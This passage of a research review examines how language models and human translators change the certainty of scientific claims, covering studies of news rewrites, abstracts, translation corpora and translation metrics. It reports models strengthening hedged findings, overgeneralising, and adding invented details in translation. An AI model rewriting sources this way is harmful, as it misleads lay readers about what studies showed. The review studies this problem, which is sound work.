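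Shortening could still explain the shift, because hedges are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. They predicted whether a rewrite would sound more certain from the task, the change in length, the similarity in meaning and the model that wrote it. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain (coefficient −0.96), but news rewriting still raised the chance after adjusting for the other factors (coefficient 0.74). If the regression was logistic, the usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome, 0.74 means that the odds roughly doubled.

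The team then looked only at rewrites whose length was within one word of the source's. In the news task, several models still strengthened about 45% to 55% of these. That is close to the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini strengthened across all their news rewrites, so lack of space can't be the main reason for the errors. The direction of change in this subset varied considerably between models and tasks, though. A model can also drop "possibly" and add a different word without changing the length, but then it has left out the hedge when there was room for it.

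Tweets offer another rough test because they are much shorter than news articles. In Wührl and colleagues' human ratings, tweets were much more likely than news to widen a finding's scope but no more likely to raise its certainty. The team also ran trained classifiers on a larger set of 35,150 news pairs and 72,032 tweet pairs, and found that tweets raised certainty more often than news did. The classifiers made many errors, so this disagreement is hard to settle. Writers with little space may be more likely to cut details about who was studied than words such as "may".

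### Whether an abstract is a fair standard

The last part of the deflationary case concerns what counts as an error. In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee's study uses abstracts as the standard. An abstract is one of the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, researchers are expected to interpret their results and connect them to other work, which usually means generalising. Grawitch argues that readers want a summary to do some of this too. A summary that goes beyond the abstract's wording may therefore contain a reasonable inference, which the study cannot distinguish from an exaggeration.

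Peters and Chin-Yee concede that evidence can warrant a generic claim, that science depends on generalising from samples, and that the public wants to know what a result means for people now. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text is owed a faithful account of it, so any change in scope is a fault even if the broader claim is true.

This answer is convincing for the task tested. In most of the tests, the models received only the abstract, so they had no discussion section from which to draw a broader conclusion. An expert might have grounds to generalise, but a reader of the summary could not tell whether the authors or the summariser had done so. When the models received full articles, their summaries still contained broad conclusions more often than the articles did. The objection would be stronger if the user had asked what a study means for patients, because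 that question invites an inference.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts from Peters and Chin-Yee's study on their own paper. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch calls this test anecdotal, and one paper is too little to show that newer models have improved.

Abstracts also vary in how cautious they are. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 88 of the 100 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *Science* contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of those from medical journals. The apparent restraint of a standard abstract is partly a convention of medical writing. A model that wrote every summary in the style of a *Nature* abstract would score badly on the medical half of the texts, though well on the rest.

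An abstract can also overstate its own study. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, checked 70 press releases and 41 news stories about clinical trials for "spin", meaning an emphasis on a treatment's benefits that the trial's results did not support. Only four news stories contained spin when the abstract had none. A faithful summary of an abstract with spin would also be misleading, but the researchers would be at fault.

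The 2014 study of university press releases gives another reason to keep the original text as the baseline. It assumes that pressure to publish already leads most scientists to make the strongest claims they can justify. If so, a rewriter who strengthens those claims will usually overstate them. Some papers are surely too cautious, but the press releases that went beyond their papers rarely gave a reason for doing so.

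This debate doesn't affect the results for paraphrased sentences, because the model had only one finding to restate, the judge compared the two versions directly, and someone who asks for a paraphrase of "may reduce" isn't asking for an interpretation.

### Whether readers notice the difference

Laypeople in the survey by Peters and colleagues read generics more broadly than most scientists did, and also found them more credible. Changing "was effective" to "is effective" may therefore mislead readers who don't take the generic as shorthand for a result in one sample.

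So the people most likely to rely on a summary are less inclined to discount a sweeping claim than the specialists who could check it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics even higher, so a model might also judge poorly whether its own summary overgeneralises. The survey asked for ratings and did not test whether a generic would change a decision, such as whether to take a drug.

These results partly support the deflationary view, because scientists write generics themselves. Even if a summary preserved a paper's generics exactly, a lay reader could still interpret them more broadly than a specialist would.

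## Do human translators strengthen hedged claims?

Translators usually have no reason to shorten a text or make it sound newsworthy, so their work is a good test of whether rewriting by itself shifts certainty. They have to replace every hedge, and the closest equivalent in the other language may be firmer or weaker. Translation scholars have also long argued that translators tend to spell out what a source leaves implicit, a habit called explicitation, which could make claims sound more certain. Researchers have found far fewer hedges in translated academic English than in similar texts originally written in English, but most of the difference seems to come from the source texts rather than from translation.

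### Explicitation and the claim that it is universal

*The textual degree of technicality as a potential factor* (Krüger, 2016) traces the term "explicitation" to Vinay and Darbelnet, who used it in 1958 for a technique translators could choose to apply. The reverse is called implicitation.

Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, defines implicit information more strictly, as information that a text does not state but that the reader might be able to infer. A translator who writes "the lake Alster" for the German "die Alster" adds something that most English readers would not know. Sometimes the target language's grammar requires the translator to be more specific. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", with slightly different meanings, so anyone translating from English has to pick one and therefore says more than the source did.

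In 1986 Blum-Kulka proposed the explicitation hypothesis, which holds that interpreting a source makes the translation more explicit, beyond any increase caused by differences between the two languages. She was writing about the links between sentences, such as "therefore" and "this", but later researchers extended the idea to translation in general. Many regarded explicitation as a "universal of translation", a feature that typically appears in translated texts whatever the languages. Most scholars now use "universal" to mean a tendency rather than a strict law, and Krüger calls the evidence even for a tendency "highly inconclusive".

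In a well-known study, Olohan and Baker compared the use of the optional "that" (as in "she said that she was happy") in English translations and in texts originally written in English, with about 3.5 million words of each. After "say", translators included "that" 50.2% of the time, compared with 23.7% for writers of the untranslated texts. After "tell", the figures were 62.7% and 41.5%. Olohan and Baker took this as evidence that translators subconsciously make texts more explicit.

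Becher objects that French and Italian require an equivalent of "that", so the translators may have carried it over. They may also have preferred a more formal style. Olohan and Baker compared only English texts, so they could not rule out either explanation.

Kenny later repeated the test on novels and stories translated from German, with access to the source texts. The published percentages imply that translators added "that" in about 21 of every 100 uses of "say" and dropped its German equivalent in about 12. Becher replies that a stylistic difference between German and English could produce the same imbalance.

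### The asymmetry hypothesis and the translator's risk

Klaudy's asymmetry hypothesis is that translators add words more readily than they remove them, so additions in one direction often exceed omissions in the other. If differences between languages explained everything, the two should match. For example, translators working into English would remove the kinds of words that translators working into German add to suit German usage.

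Klaudy and Károly found an example in the verbs that introduce speech. They took 100 instances from George Orwell's *1984*, most of them "say", and counted 14 different verbs. The Hungarian translator used 32, in keeping with the more varied style of Hungarian fiction. Translators of two Hungarian novels into English could have reduced the variety to suit English readers, but they barely did. One novel had 56 different verbs in both versions, and the other went from 27 to 24.

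Becher explains the imbalance with an argument from Pym, who describes translators as managing risk. Readers who cannot follow a translation tend to blame the translator. Because saying too little can leave readers lost and extra words do little harm, a cautious translator adds words when in doubt and hesitates to cut them. On this account, scientists who write for the public would share the habit, since they run the same risk.

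### Becher's business texts

To find out when and why translators make a text more explicit, Becher studied 16 English and 27 German business texts with their translations, about 89,000 words in all. Most were letters to shareholders published between 1999 and 2002. Becher read every text several times, marked each place where the translation was more or less explicit than its source, and looked for a reason. The table's counts combine the study's three kinds of shift: references to the writer or reader, links between sentences, and details about people, things and events.

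| Direction | Made more explicit | Made less explicit |
|---|---|---|
| English into German | 620 | 314 |
| German into English | 578 | 431 |

The totals fit the asymmetry hypothesis. Translators into German made 620 passages more explicit, while translators into English made 431 less explicit. Similarly, translators into English made 578 passages more explicit, while translators into German made 314 less explicit. But the imbalance disappeared for some kinds of word. Translators into German added adverbs such as "wieder" ("again") 40 times, and translators into English left them out 41 times. Becher attributes this to German readers' greater tolerance for such words and to differences in grammar.

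Becher found a likely cause for nearly every shift, such as a gap in the vocabulary, a free slot in the sentence or readers' expectations. Becher therefore saw no need to assume that explicitation is inherent in translation.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Becher did the coding alone and looked for a cause after finding each shift, and a skilled linguist can usually think of one. Becher's list of causes also includes a general strategy of being explicit to avoid misunderstanding, which in a corpus would look much like the tendency Blum-Kulka described. The study does show that the amount of explicitation depends heavily on the languages and the type of word. Krüger found signs that it also depends on how technical a text is, but compared only one source text of each kind.

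### Why explicitness does not predict lost hedges

A more explicit translation is not necessarily a more certain one. Suppose that a source text, shown here in English, reads:

> We coated the cells. In first tests, capacity loss was slower.

Each of these constructed translations makes something explicit:

| Translation | What it spells out | Effect on certainty |
|---|---|---|
| We coated the cells. In first tests, capacity loss was therefore slower. | A causal link between the two sentences | Strengthens the claim that the coating helped |
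| We coated the battery cells. In first tests, their capacity loss was slower. | Which cells, and whose capacity | None |
| We coated the cells. In first tests, capacity loss appeared to be slower. | The doubt that "first tests" implied | Adds a hedge |

If the source had said "may have been slower" and the translator wrote "was slower", this would not be explicitation, because the translator would have removed a doubt that the source stated openly. It would not be implicitation either if readers could not infer the missing "may".

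Becher applies this reasoning to a company report in which an executive wrote "I strongly believe" and the German translation had only "I believe". Readers of the German cannot recover "strongly", so Becher treats the change as a loss of meaning and leaves it out of the counts. A general tendency towards explicitness is therefore no reason to expect translators to drop hedges. If anything, a translator who prefers to spell things out should keep a "may" and occasionally add one.

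Becher's counts cannot test that prediction because they exclude modal words such as "probably" and "may". Becher was unsure what explicitness would mean for such words. The study also set aside several dozen changes that softened or intensified a statement.

The published examples include some of these cases, and the effects differ. Deleting "strongly" weakened the executive's claim. In another report, surveys "indicated" a rise in oil companies' spending, and the German translator used a phrase closer to "lead one to suppose", which is arguably more tentative. A popular science article described a virus as "probably accounting for even more cases" of liver disease than heavy drinking. The German version kept "probably" but made the reasoning more explicit by adding "thus", which linked this statement to the virus's place among the main causes.

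Translators can also mistranslate a hedge. *The Translation of Circumlocution in Arabic Short Stories into English* (2024) discusses a story whose translator wrote that attackers "would certainly have killed him". The study reads the Arabic as a hedge and suggests "were about to kill him" instead. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### Geography articles translated from Slovene

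In *Hedging devices in Slovene-English Translation*, Pisanski Peterlin counted hedges directly. The corpus has about 500,000 words in three sets of 30 geography articles: Slovene originals, their English translations, and articles that native speakers wrote in English. Pisanski Peterlin searched the two English sets for a list of hedges and removed by hand the hits that did not express uncertainty. The table gives the rates per 10,000 words.

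| Type of hedge | Translations | English originals |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs such as "suggest" and "seem" | 15.8 | 43.1 |
| Modal verbs such as "may" and "could" | 10.0 | 41.2 |
| Adverbs such as "probably" | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Adjectives and nouns such as "possible" | 6.3 | 14.2 |
| All hedges | 53.7 | 119.1 |

The translations had fewer than half as many hedges as the English originals. Poor English is unlikely to be the main reason, because most of the translators were native speakers.

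The difference may come from how Slovene expresses uncertainty. Adverbs are the usual way to hedge in Slovene, and their rate was about the same in both sets. Slovene has only two modal verbs of possibility, one of which is largely restricted to negative sentences, and no direct equivalent of "this suggests that". The translators apparently reproduced the hedges they found in roughly the same form, and seldom wrote "may" or "suggest" when nothing in the Slovene prompted it.

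Pisanski Peterlin checked this against the sources for two words, "may" and "might". They served as hedges 323 times in the English originals but only 24 times in the translations. In 16 of those 24, the translator was translating a Slovene adverb. In the other eight, the Slovene had no hedge and the translator added one. One Slovene author wrote that in certain cases measures "are also necessary", and the translator wrote that some "may be necessary".

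These additions show that translators sometimes weaken a claim. The check cannot show how often they strengthened one, because it started from hedges in the English translations and would miss any Slovene hedge that a translator had deleted. Finding deletions would require starting from every hedge in the Slovene texts and looking for its English counterpart.

Some hedges may also have become firmer in translation. The Slovene authors used many different adverbs, including "morda" ("perhaps") and "verjetno" ("probably"), but the translators relied heavily on "probably". They may sometimes have translated "morda" as "probably", but Pisanski Peterlin did not trace each "probably" back to its source, so how often this happened, if at all, is unknown.

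Human translators do not always narrow the range of words for knowledge and doubt. In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025), the human translation of a novel used a slightly wider range than the original. A wider range does not necessarily mean more hedges, though.

Another weakness of the comparison with English originals is that the translated articles came from a Slovene journal mainly about Slovenia, while the originals came from an international journal of applied geography. A description of a local landscape may need fewer hedges than an attempt to explain land use, whatever language the author writes in, so some of the gap may reflect what the articles were about.

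### Medical abstracts translated from Chinese

*Interactional metadiscourse in translated and non-translated medical research article abstracts* (Liu, Yin and Cheung, 2024) found a similar shortage of hedges in a much larger sample. It compared 1,000 English abstracts translated from Chinese, from ten leading Chinese journals, with 1,000 abstracts from ten leading English-language journals. The translated abstracts averaged 5.59 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 10.15 in the non-translated abstracts.

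A program identified the hedges from a word list, and some of the words it counted may not be hedges. For example, the list includes "reported", which was far more common in the originals and often describes what a patient said or what an earlier trial found. Without "reported" and "reports", the translations would still have fewer hedges, at about 4.5 per 1,000 words compared with 8.1 in the originals.

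Liu and colleagues also conclude that the translations were more assertive, because they averaged 10.17 boosters per 1,000 words against 8.07 in the originals. This result is much less secure, because it depends on giving short abstracts as much weight as long ones. Dividing all the boosters by all the words reverses the difference, giving about 6.0 per 1,000 in the translations and 6.6 in the originals.

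"Significantly" makes up 72% of the boosters in the translations, compared with 13% in the originals. In a medical abstract, the word usually refers to the result of a statistical test, so its frequency may reflect how writers present their data rather than how sure they sound.

To find out why hedges were missing, Liu and colleagues searched the Chinese abstracts. They found 112 uses of "keneng" ("may", "likely" or "possible"), 14 of a word for "about" and one of a word for "uncertain". Other hedges were rare. They conclude that the shortage arose mainly because the Chinese authors hedged little, and that the translators, sometimes the authors themselves, did not adapt the texts to English habits.

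The translators may even have added hedges. "May" appears 213 times in the translations, nearly twice as often as "keneng" in the sources, and "could" appears another 117 times. Some uses of "could" probably translate a Chinese word for ability, and totals cannot show how any particular sentence was translated. Still, if the search of the Chinese texts was reasonably complete, translation is unlikely to have removed hedges overall.

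Liu and colleagues trace the Chinese authors' firmer style to Confucian respect for authority, and the English style to a Greek tradition of debate. They did not test this, and there are simpler explanations. The translated abstracts averaged 172 words and the originals 289, so the translated ones had less room for discussion. The two sets of journals may also publish different kinds of study.

### Popular science translated into German

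The Slovene and Chinese studies both concern translation into English, which seems to be a heavily hedged language. Hu and Cao, cited by Liu and colleagues, found more hedges in English applied linguistics abstracts than in Chinese ones. Translators who work from English into a language with fewer hedges face the opposite situation.

In *To hedge or not to hedge*, Kranich (2011) compared English popular science articles, their German translations and articles originally written in German. The English articles used markers such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" much more often than the German originals did, and the translations fell in between. Kranich interprets this as a sign that the translators partly adapted the articles to German conventions and partly retained the English style.

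This is the clearest sign that translators sometimes reduce hedging, because the translations were made from these English articles. The translators must have dropped some markers of doubt or replaced them with wording that Kranich did not count. English has more markers of mere possibility, such as "maybe", while German tends to use markers of high probability, such as "probably". A translator who followed German habits and turned "maybe" into "probably" would strengthen the claim.

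But German readers may not notice the difference. If German science writers normally hedge less, German readers may take an unhedged sentence as less absolute than English readers would. Settling this would take a study in which readers of each version rated how sure the author sounded, because word counts don't measure how readers interpret a sentence.

### Does translation itself remove hedges?

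The differences in these studies have two main explanations. One is that translation itself removes hedges, whatever the languages. The other is that translators follow the hedging conventions of either the source or the target language. The explanations lead to different predictions, shown here for English, which has more hedges, and German, which has fewer.

| Explanation | English into German | German into English |
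|---|---|---|
| Translation itself removes hedges | Fewer than the source | Fewer than the source |
| Translators reproduce source habits | As many as the source | As many as the source, but fewer than English originals |
| Translators adapt to target conventions | Fewer than the source | More than the source |

Kranich's result covers only translation from English, so it fits both the first and third rows. Translation into English is more informative because removal and adaptation predict opposite changes there. The limited evidence from that direction counts against removal. The Chinese totals suggest that translators added hedges if they changed the number at all, and the Slovene check found additions, although it could not have found deletions. Translators into English seem mostly to reproduce the source, with some adaptation to English habits.

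Translators may leave hedges alone because they do not feel entitled to change an author's commitment to a claim. Pisanski Peterlin describes research by Mauranen in which language editors deliberately left hedges unchanged because they considered hedging the author's business. Markkanen and Schröder, by contrast, found that scholars who translated their own work added and removed hedges. These scholars knew how sure they were, so they could adjust the wording without worrying about misrepresenting anyone.

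A study of German and English material from the European Parliament also favours differences between languages as the explanation. *EPIC-EuroParl-UdS* (2026) reports that Kunilovskaya measured how far translated and interpreted texts differed from texts originally produced in the target language. The difficulty of transferring a passage between the languages predicted this difference better than the difficulty of understanding the source, except in interpreting from German into English. Blum-Kulka, by contrast, had attributed explicitation to the translator's interpretation of the source text. Kunilovskaya's study did not examine hedges, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

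To separate the explanations properly, researchers would need a corpus of original texts in two languages, with translations of each set into the other language. The originals would show how much the languages differ in hedging, and the translations would show whether the number of hedges falls in both directions of translation or falls in one and rises in the other. Researchers would also need to look for each hedge's counterpart, working from the source to find deletions and from the translation to find additions.

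Becher's corpus of business texts already has these four parts. A researcher could code the modal words there that the original study left out, although shareholder letters are very different from scientific papers.

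## Do language models keep hedges when they translate?

Human translators seem to keep most hedges. Language models may do the same, but a brief search found no study that counts the hedges in both a text and a model's translation of it. The closest study found was *The Pen is Mightier Than the Algorithm?* (Huang, Yao and Li, 2026), which compares research abstracts translated by models and by people on three linguistic dimensions. Such a comparison can show that models and people write differently, but not which of them kept the author's hedges.

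Indirect evidence suggests that current models usually keep explicit hedges when they translate a text once between two widely used languages. It is much less clear whether the hedges stay equally strong.

### Doubt in translated clinical notes

Some of the closest evidence comes from TransIns, an older, dedicated translation system that a hospital can run on its own computers. Bin Sumait, Gabryszak and colleagues (2023), in *Factuality Detection using Machine Translation*, wanted to train a classifier to label each condition in German clinical notes as affirmed, negated or possible. They had too few German examples, so they used TransIns to translate about 18,400 English ones.

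Some of the classifier's mistakes came from translation errors. One patient had no shortness of breath, but the German translation left out "no". In another note, "rule out" a heart attack became "Vorschriften für" ("regulations for"). When a cue was lost or garbled, the classifier classified the condition as present.

Bin Sumait and colleagues did not count these errors, but their test scores give a rough idea of how common they were. A classifier trained on the original English found 64% of the conditions marked as possible, and 85% of those it labelled possible were correct. The classifier trained on the translations also found 64%, and 80% of those it labelled possible were correct. If the program had destroyed a large share of the cues, the second classifier should have done much worse.

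This is only weak evidence that hedges survive. The German classifier was trained on the translations, so it could have learned to recognise badly translated cues as well as good ones. One label also covers several degrees of doubt, so a translation could strengthen a claim by turning "possibly" into "probably" and still keep the label "possible".

### Whether quality scores register a lost "might"

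Developers usually compare translation systems with metrics, which are programs that score translations. If a metric doesn't distinguish "might" from "will", a system that drops hedges can still score well. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) introduces a test set for finding out which errors metrics miss. Its 36,476 examples cover 68 kinds of problem, including modality.

The researchers made the modality examples from German sentences with a modal verb whose English reference translation used "must", "may", "might" or "could". They left out cases where "may" expressed permission. They translated each sentence into English with Google Translate and corrected the modal verb by hand where necessary. They then made a wrong version by deleting the modal or replacing it with one of a different strength. In one example, a freedom that "could end" under a new regulation became one that "will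 end". A metric passes if it scores the correct version higher than the wrong one.

The hand corrections could have provided the missing direct evidence for one system, Google Translate, in 2022. But Amrhein and colleagues were testing the metrics, not the translation system, so they did not report how many corrections they made.

A constructed example shows why a metric might prefer the wrong version. Suppose that the German source is "Die Beschichtung könnte den Kapazitätsverlust verlangsamt haben", and the reference translation is "The coating may have slowed capacity loss." A simple metric called ROUGE-1 counts the words that a translation shares with the reference:

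> score = 2 × shared words / (words in translation + words in reference)

The reference has seven words.

| Translation | Words | Shared with reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coating might have slowed the loss of capacity. | 9 | 6 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| The coating slowed capacity loss. | 5 | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The second translation omits the hedge but scores higher because all its words match the reference. The first is faithful but loses points because it uses "might" instead of "may" and "the loss of capacity" instead of "capacity loss".

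More advanced metrics compare meanings, and some use only the source, without the reference. Amrhein and colleagues scored each metric from −1 to 1. Adding 1 to the score and halving the result gives the share of pairs that the metric ranked correctly, so 0 means half. They published no separate score for modality, so the last column below gives the score for the group of mistranslations that includes it, along with errors such as overly literal translations and swapped word order.

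| Metric | What it compares the translation with | Omitted phrases | Mistranslations, including modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Wording of the reference | 72% | 37% |
| BERTScore | Meaning of the reference | 88% | 68% |
| COMETKiwi | Meaning of the source | 92% | 82% |
| Average of 24 metrics | | 86% | 67% |

BLEU, for many years the standard metric in the field, did worse than chance on these mistranslations. The metrics were much better at detecting missing phrases, so they might detect a lost caveat, such as "we did not test it below freezing", more often than a lost "may". However, the modality examples are a small part of their group, so the true figures for modality could be well above or below those in the table.

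*ACES* (2023), a follow-up on the next year's metrics, again found that no metric was clearly best. BLEU still ranked only 39% of all mistranslations correctly, compared with 81% for COMETKiwi. Good scores on these metrics, especially the older ones, are therefore weak evidence that a translation system keeps hedges.

### How well models keep "not"

Negation resembles hedging in some ways. It often depends on one short word, languages express it differently, and losing it changes the claim without making the sentence ungrammatical. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models translated short sentences such as "She is not at the store" from English into Vietnamese, and from Vietnamese, French and Chinese into English.

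Each model translated two sets of 100 negated sentences from each language. From English, Vietnamese and French, every model kept the negation in at least 93 sentences per set. From Chinese, the counts ranged from 88 to 97. These figures are too low, because the automatic check counted only words such as "not". Nguyen and colleagues read the 49 translations that failed the check in one of the Chinese sets and found that 44 expressed the negation in another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear". That leaves at most five real losses in 600 translations, or less than 1%.

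To look for the reason, the researchers also recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, and averaged the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity during translation usually made the output negative, and subtracting it usually made a negative output positive. The difference measured in English had the same effect on sentences in the other three languages. The models therefore seem to represent negation in much the same way across languages, which may help them preserve it in translation.

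The study did not look for a similar representation of doubt, and hedges are probably harder to preserve. Its short test sentences used only the main marker of negation in each language, such as "ne … pas" in French, whereas scientists can choose among dozens of hedges of different strengths. Dropping a "not" also reverses the meaning and often makes the sentence absurd, but a sentence without its "may" usually still sounds reasonable. The success with negation is therefore probably an upper limit on how well the same models would keep hedges.

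The same design would work for hedges with little change. Researchers could pair "The coating slows capacity loss" with "The coating may slow capacity loss", have a model translate both, and count how often the translations keep the difference. They would also need to grade the strength of each translated hedge, because "may" could become a word that means "probably".

### Additions that explain and additions that invent

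Models also add words when they translate. Some additions spell out what the source text implies, as human translators also do (explicitation), while others are invented. Vasileva and Sim, of the translation company Language Weaver, tried to distinguish the two in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026).

In the clearest example of explicitation, a model translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian as "Al's shop was around the corner". Another Italian translation expanded "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, into words an Italian reader would understand. In an example of an invented addition, the English sentence mentioned only "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", but the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea, which may well be right.

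Vasileva and Sim examined 197 text segments that models had translated from English into Italian in 2023. Professional translators had commented on these segments and identified unwarranted additions in 22 of them (11%). The rate may differ for translations in general, since translators may be more likely to comment on segments that have problems.

The researchers then tested a detector that matches each Italian word to an English one and flags any run of two or more Italian words without a match.

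| Result | Segments |
|---|---|
| Unwarranted additions found | 17 |
| Unwarranted additions missed | 5 |
| False alarms | 59 |
| False alarms that were strictly explicitation | 3 |

Most of the other false alarms came from faulty matching or ordinary differences between the languages. For example, the Italian translation needed three words for "get". These segments contain at least three cases of explicitation, but the detector would have missed any that added only one word. Vasileva and Sim note that only some models are good at explicitation, and took their clearest examples from translations that models made in 2025.

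None of these counts concerns hedges, but one borderline case involves doubt. An English writer was "keeping our fingers crossed" that a film would be selected for a festival, and the model's Italian translation added "and we hope". The researchers were unsure whether to count this as an error. The idiom already implies that the outcome is uncertain, so the model only made existing doubt explicit, as a translator who favours explicitness should.

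Other additions made a text more enthusiastic. A balcony with "a view of the sea" became one with a breathtaking view, and a large screen became large and bright. A fluent translation can therefore be more emphatic than its source, even when its claims are no more certain.

This kind of detector is badly suited to finding changed hedges. All five of the additions it missed were single words, and an added hedge can be just one word, such as "forse" ("perhaps"). A deleted hedge leaves no extra words in the translation for it to flag.

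### Repeated translation

A text may pass through several translations, for example when a website translates an article that was itself a translation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, using 450 English texts of 100 to 200 words each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. A model translated each text into another language and back into English, then repeated the round trip on its own output up to 100 times.

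The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai as the other language. Five metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, measured how similar each new English version was to the original. A further measure, FActScore, splits a text into small factual statements and uses a judge model to count how many the original supports.

Texts stayed more accurate when translated through French, German and Dutch than through Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. With either model, the factual score for news articles fell about five times as steeply through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less of some languages in training. Chains with more languages and models tended to lose information faster. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the factual score fell to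 0.054 after ten rounds, so only about one statement in 20 still matched the original.

The paper's opening example concerns facts, not certainty. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the text had been translated into Thai and back twice, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten round trips, the fine went to a bus. After 100, a small car received compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

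No version contains a "may" or a "reportedly", so the invented explosion sounds as certain as the fine in the original. The closest thing to a hedge is "up to", which makes a number less exact, and Pei and Jurgens found that doubt about a number hardly changes how certain a finding sounds. The example shows that a model can lose nearly all the facts in a text without changing how certain the text sounds.

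The experiment's measures would not reliably detect a text that keeps its facts but loses its hedges. If "may have slowed" became "slowed", a strict judge might reject the statement as unsupported, but a lenient one might accept it. The similarity scores would change little because so few words differ. Hedges could plausibly disappear gradually in such a chain, since Belem and colleagues saw "could be" become "may be present" and then "are present" when a model repeatedly paraphrased English.

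#### Temperature and stricter prompts

Mohamed and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the damage, using Llama and 30 news articles. At a temperature close to zero, the factual score for translation through French fell in the first two rounds and then levelled off. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and kept falling.

The levelling off makes sense because, at such a low temperature, a model can reach a text that further round trips don't change. Any hedge left after the first rounds would then remain, but hedges already lost would not come back.

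The team also compared three prompts. The loosest contained only a request for a translation, the standard one included an instruction to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest included an instruction not to add, omit or modify any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more of the facts and wording. This is encouraging for hedges, but the team did not measure whether stricter prompts also preserved words such as "may".

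All these results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. Adding the slightly larger Gemma 2 9B to a chain slowed the loss a little, and current large models would probably do much better. Most people also translate a text only once, so the first round matters most to them.

### Whether readers take the translated hedge in the same way

A translator could keep every hedge and still change how sure the text sounds, if readers of the two languages respond differently to equivalent hedges. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined answers from GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The models' markers of certainty varied by language, and so did readers' reliance on them. The models were answering questions, not translating, but the finding about readers applies to translations too.

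*A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* (2025) reports that native Mandarin speakers preferred hedges oriented towards the author, while native English speakers preferred hedges oriented towards the audience. A literal translation could therefore keep a hedge that seems unusual in the other language, and readers might infer more or less doubt than the author intended.

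In the battery example, suppose that 60% of German engineers would try the coating after reading that it "könnte" have slowed capacity loss, but only 40% of English-speaking engineers would do so after reading "could have" (these numbers are invented). A translator would then have to choose between "could have", which keeps the author's word but makes readers more cautious than the German did, and "probably", which might bring the figure back up to 60% but would attribute a firmer statement to the author.

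For scientific and medical texts, translating hedges literally seems the safer default. Anyone who knows both languages can check "could" against "könnte", but checking whether "probably" has the right effect would require data on how readers of each language respond. Adjusting the hedge is easier to justify when such data exist or when the author can approve the new wording.

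## Which conditions change the size and direction of the shift?

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8% of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, but of only 20.1% of radiology sentences when it simplified them, so no single figure can describe how faithfully a model rewrites. The conditions also matter because the two main studies, Peters and Chin-Yee and Belem et al., seem to contradict each other about temperature and particular models.

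### Task

All five main models that Belem and colleagues tested changed certainty more often when they rewrote findings as news than when they paraphrased them. These are the averages across the five:

| Science task | Stronger | Weaker | Total changed (CD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 26.7% | 23.9% | 50.6% |
| News | 39.7% | 24.6% | 64.3% |

The weakened share barely changed, so almost all the extra distortion in news rewrites was strengthening. Dividing the averages gives a ratio of strengthening to weakening of 1.1 for paraphrases and 1.6 for news. (Belem and colleagues give 1.4 for paraphrases, apparently because they averaged the five models' ratios.) For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 strengthened 49.6% of its news rewrites and weakened 25.2%, whereas its published totals imply that it strengthened about 24% of its paraphrases and weakened about 24%. Much of this model's tendency to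 overstate science sentences therefore comes from the news task.

The retrained certainty scorer also detected more changes in news rewrites than in paraphrases for all five models. However, most of the increase it detected was in weakening, which rose from 10.4% to 14.4% on average, while strengthening rose only from 20.0% to 21.9%. The scorer is known to miss strengthening, so the judge's results are probably more accurate, but the effect of news style on the direction of the shift is less certain than its effect on the size.

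In radiology, four of the five models changed certainty less often when they simplified a sentence than when they paraphrased it. The average rate was 20.7% for simplifying and 29.7% for paraphrasing. Hyland's comparison of textbooks with research articles would instead suggest that simplifying a text removes hedges. The prompts may explain the lower rate, because the models were instructed to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations when simplifying, but not when paraphrasing.

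When given whole abstracts rather than single findings, the models changed a smaller share of the claims, but their changes were much more likely to strengthen them.

### Field

Paraphrasing is the only task that the models performed on single sentences from both radiology and science. On this task, every model changed certainty less often in radiology (29.7% on average) than in science (50.6%).

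Belem and colleagues suggest that this is because findings make general claims about the world. Similar claims probably appeared in the training data, so a model may use familiar, firmer wording. A radiology sentence describes one patient, and the model has no information about that patient.

Part of the gap may also exist because many of the radiology sentences were easy. Half came from a set chosen for sounding certain, which includes plain observations such as "The lungs are well inflated and clear." But the gap remains among the least certain sentences. The models strengthened 25% to 30% of the radiology ones, whereas every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the scientific ones.

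The prompts are harder to rule out as a cause. Only the prompt for paraphrasing science included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, so some of the gap may come from that instruction rather than the field. Running the same prompt on both sets of sentences would separate the two effects.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A model cannot strengthen a sentence that already sounds completely certain or weaken one that is already as tentative as possible. These limits, called ceiling and floor effects, can make a model look faithful when it had no room to make an error.

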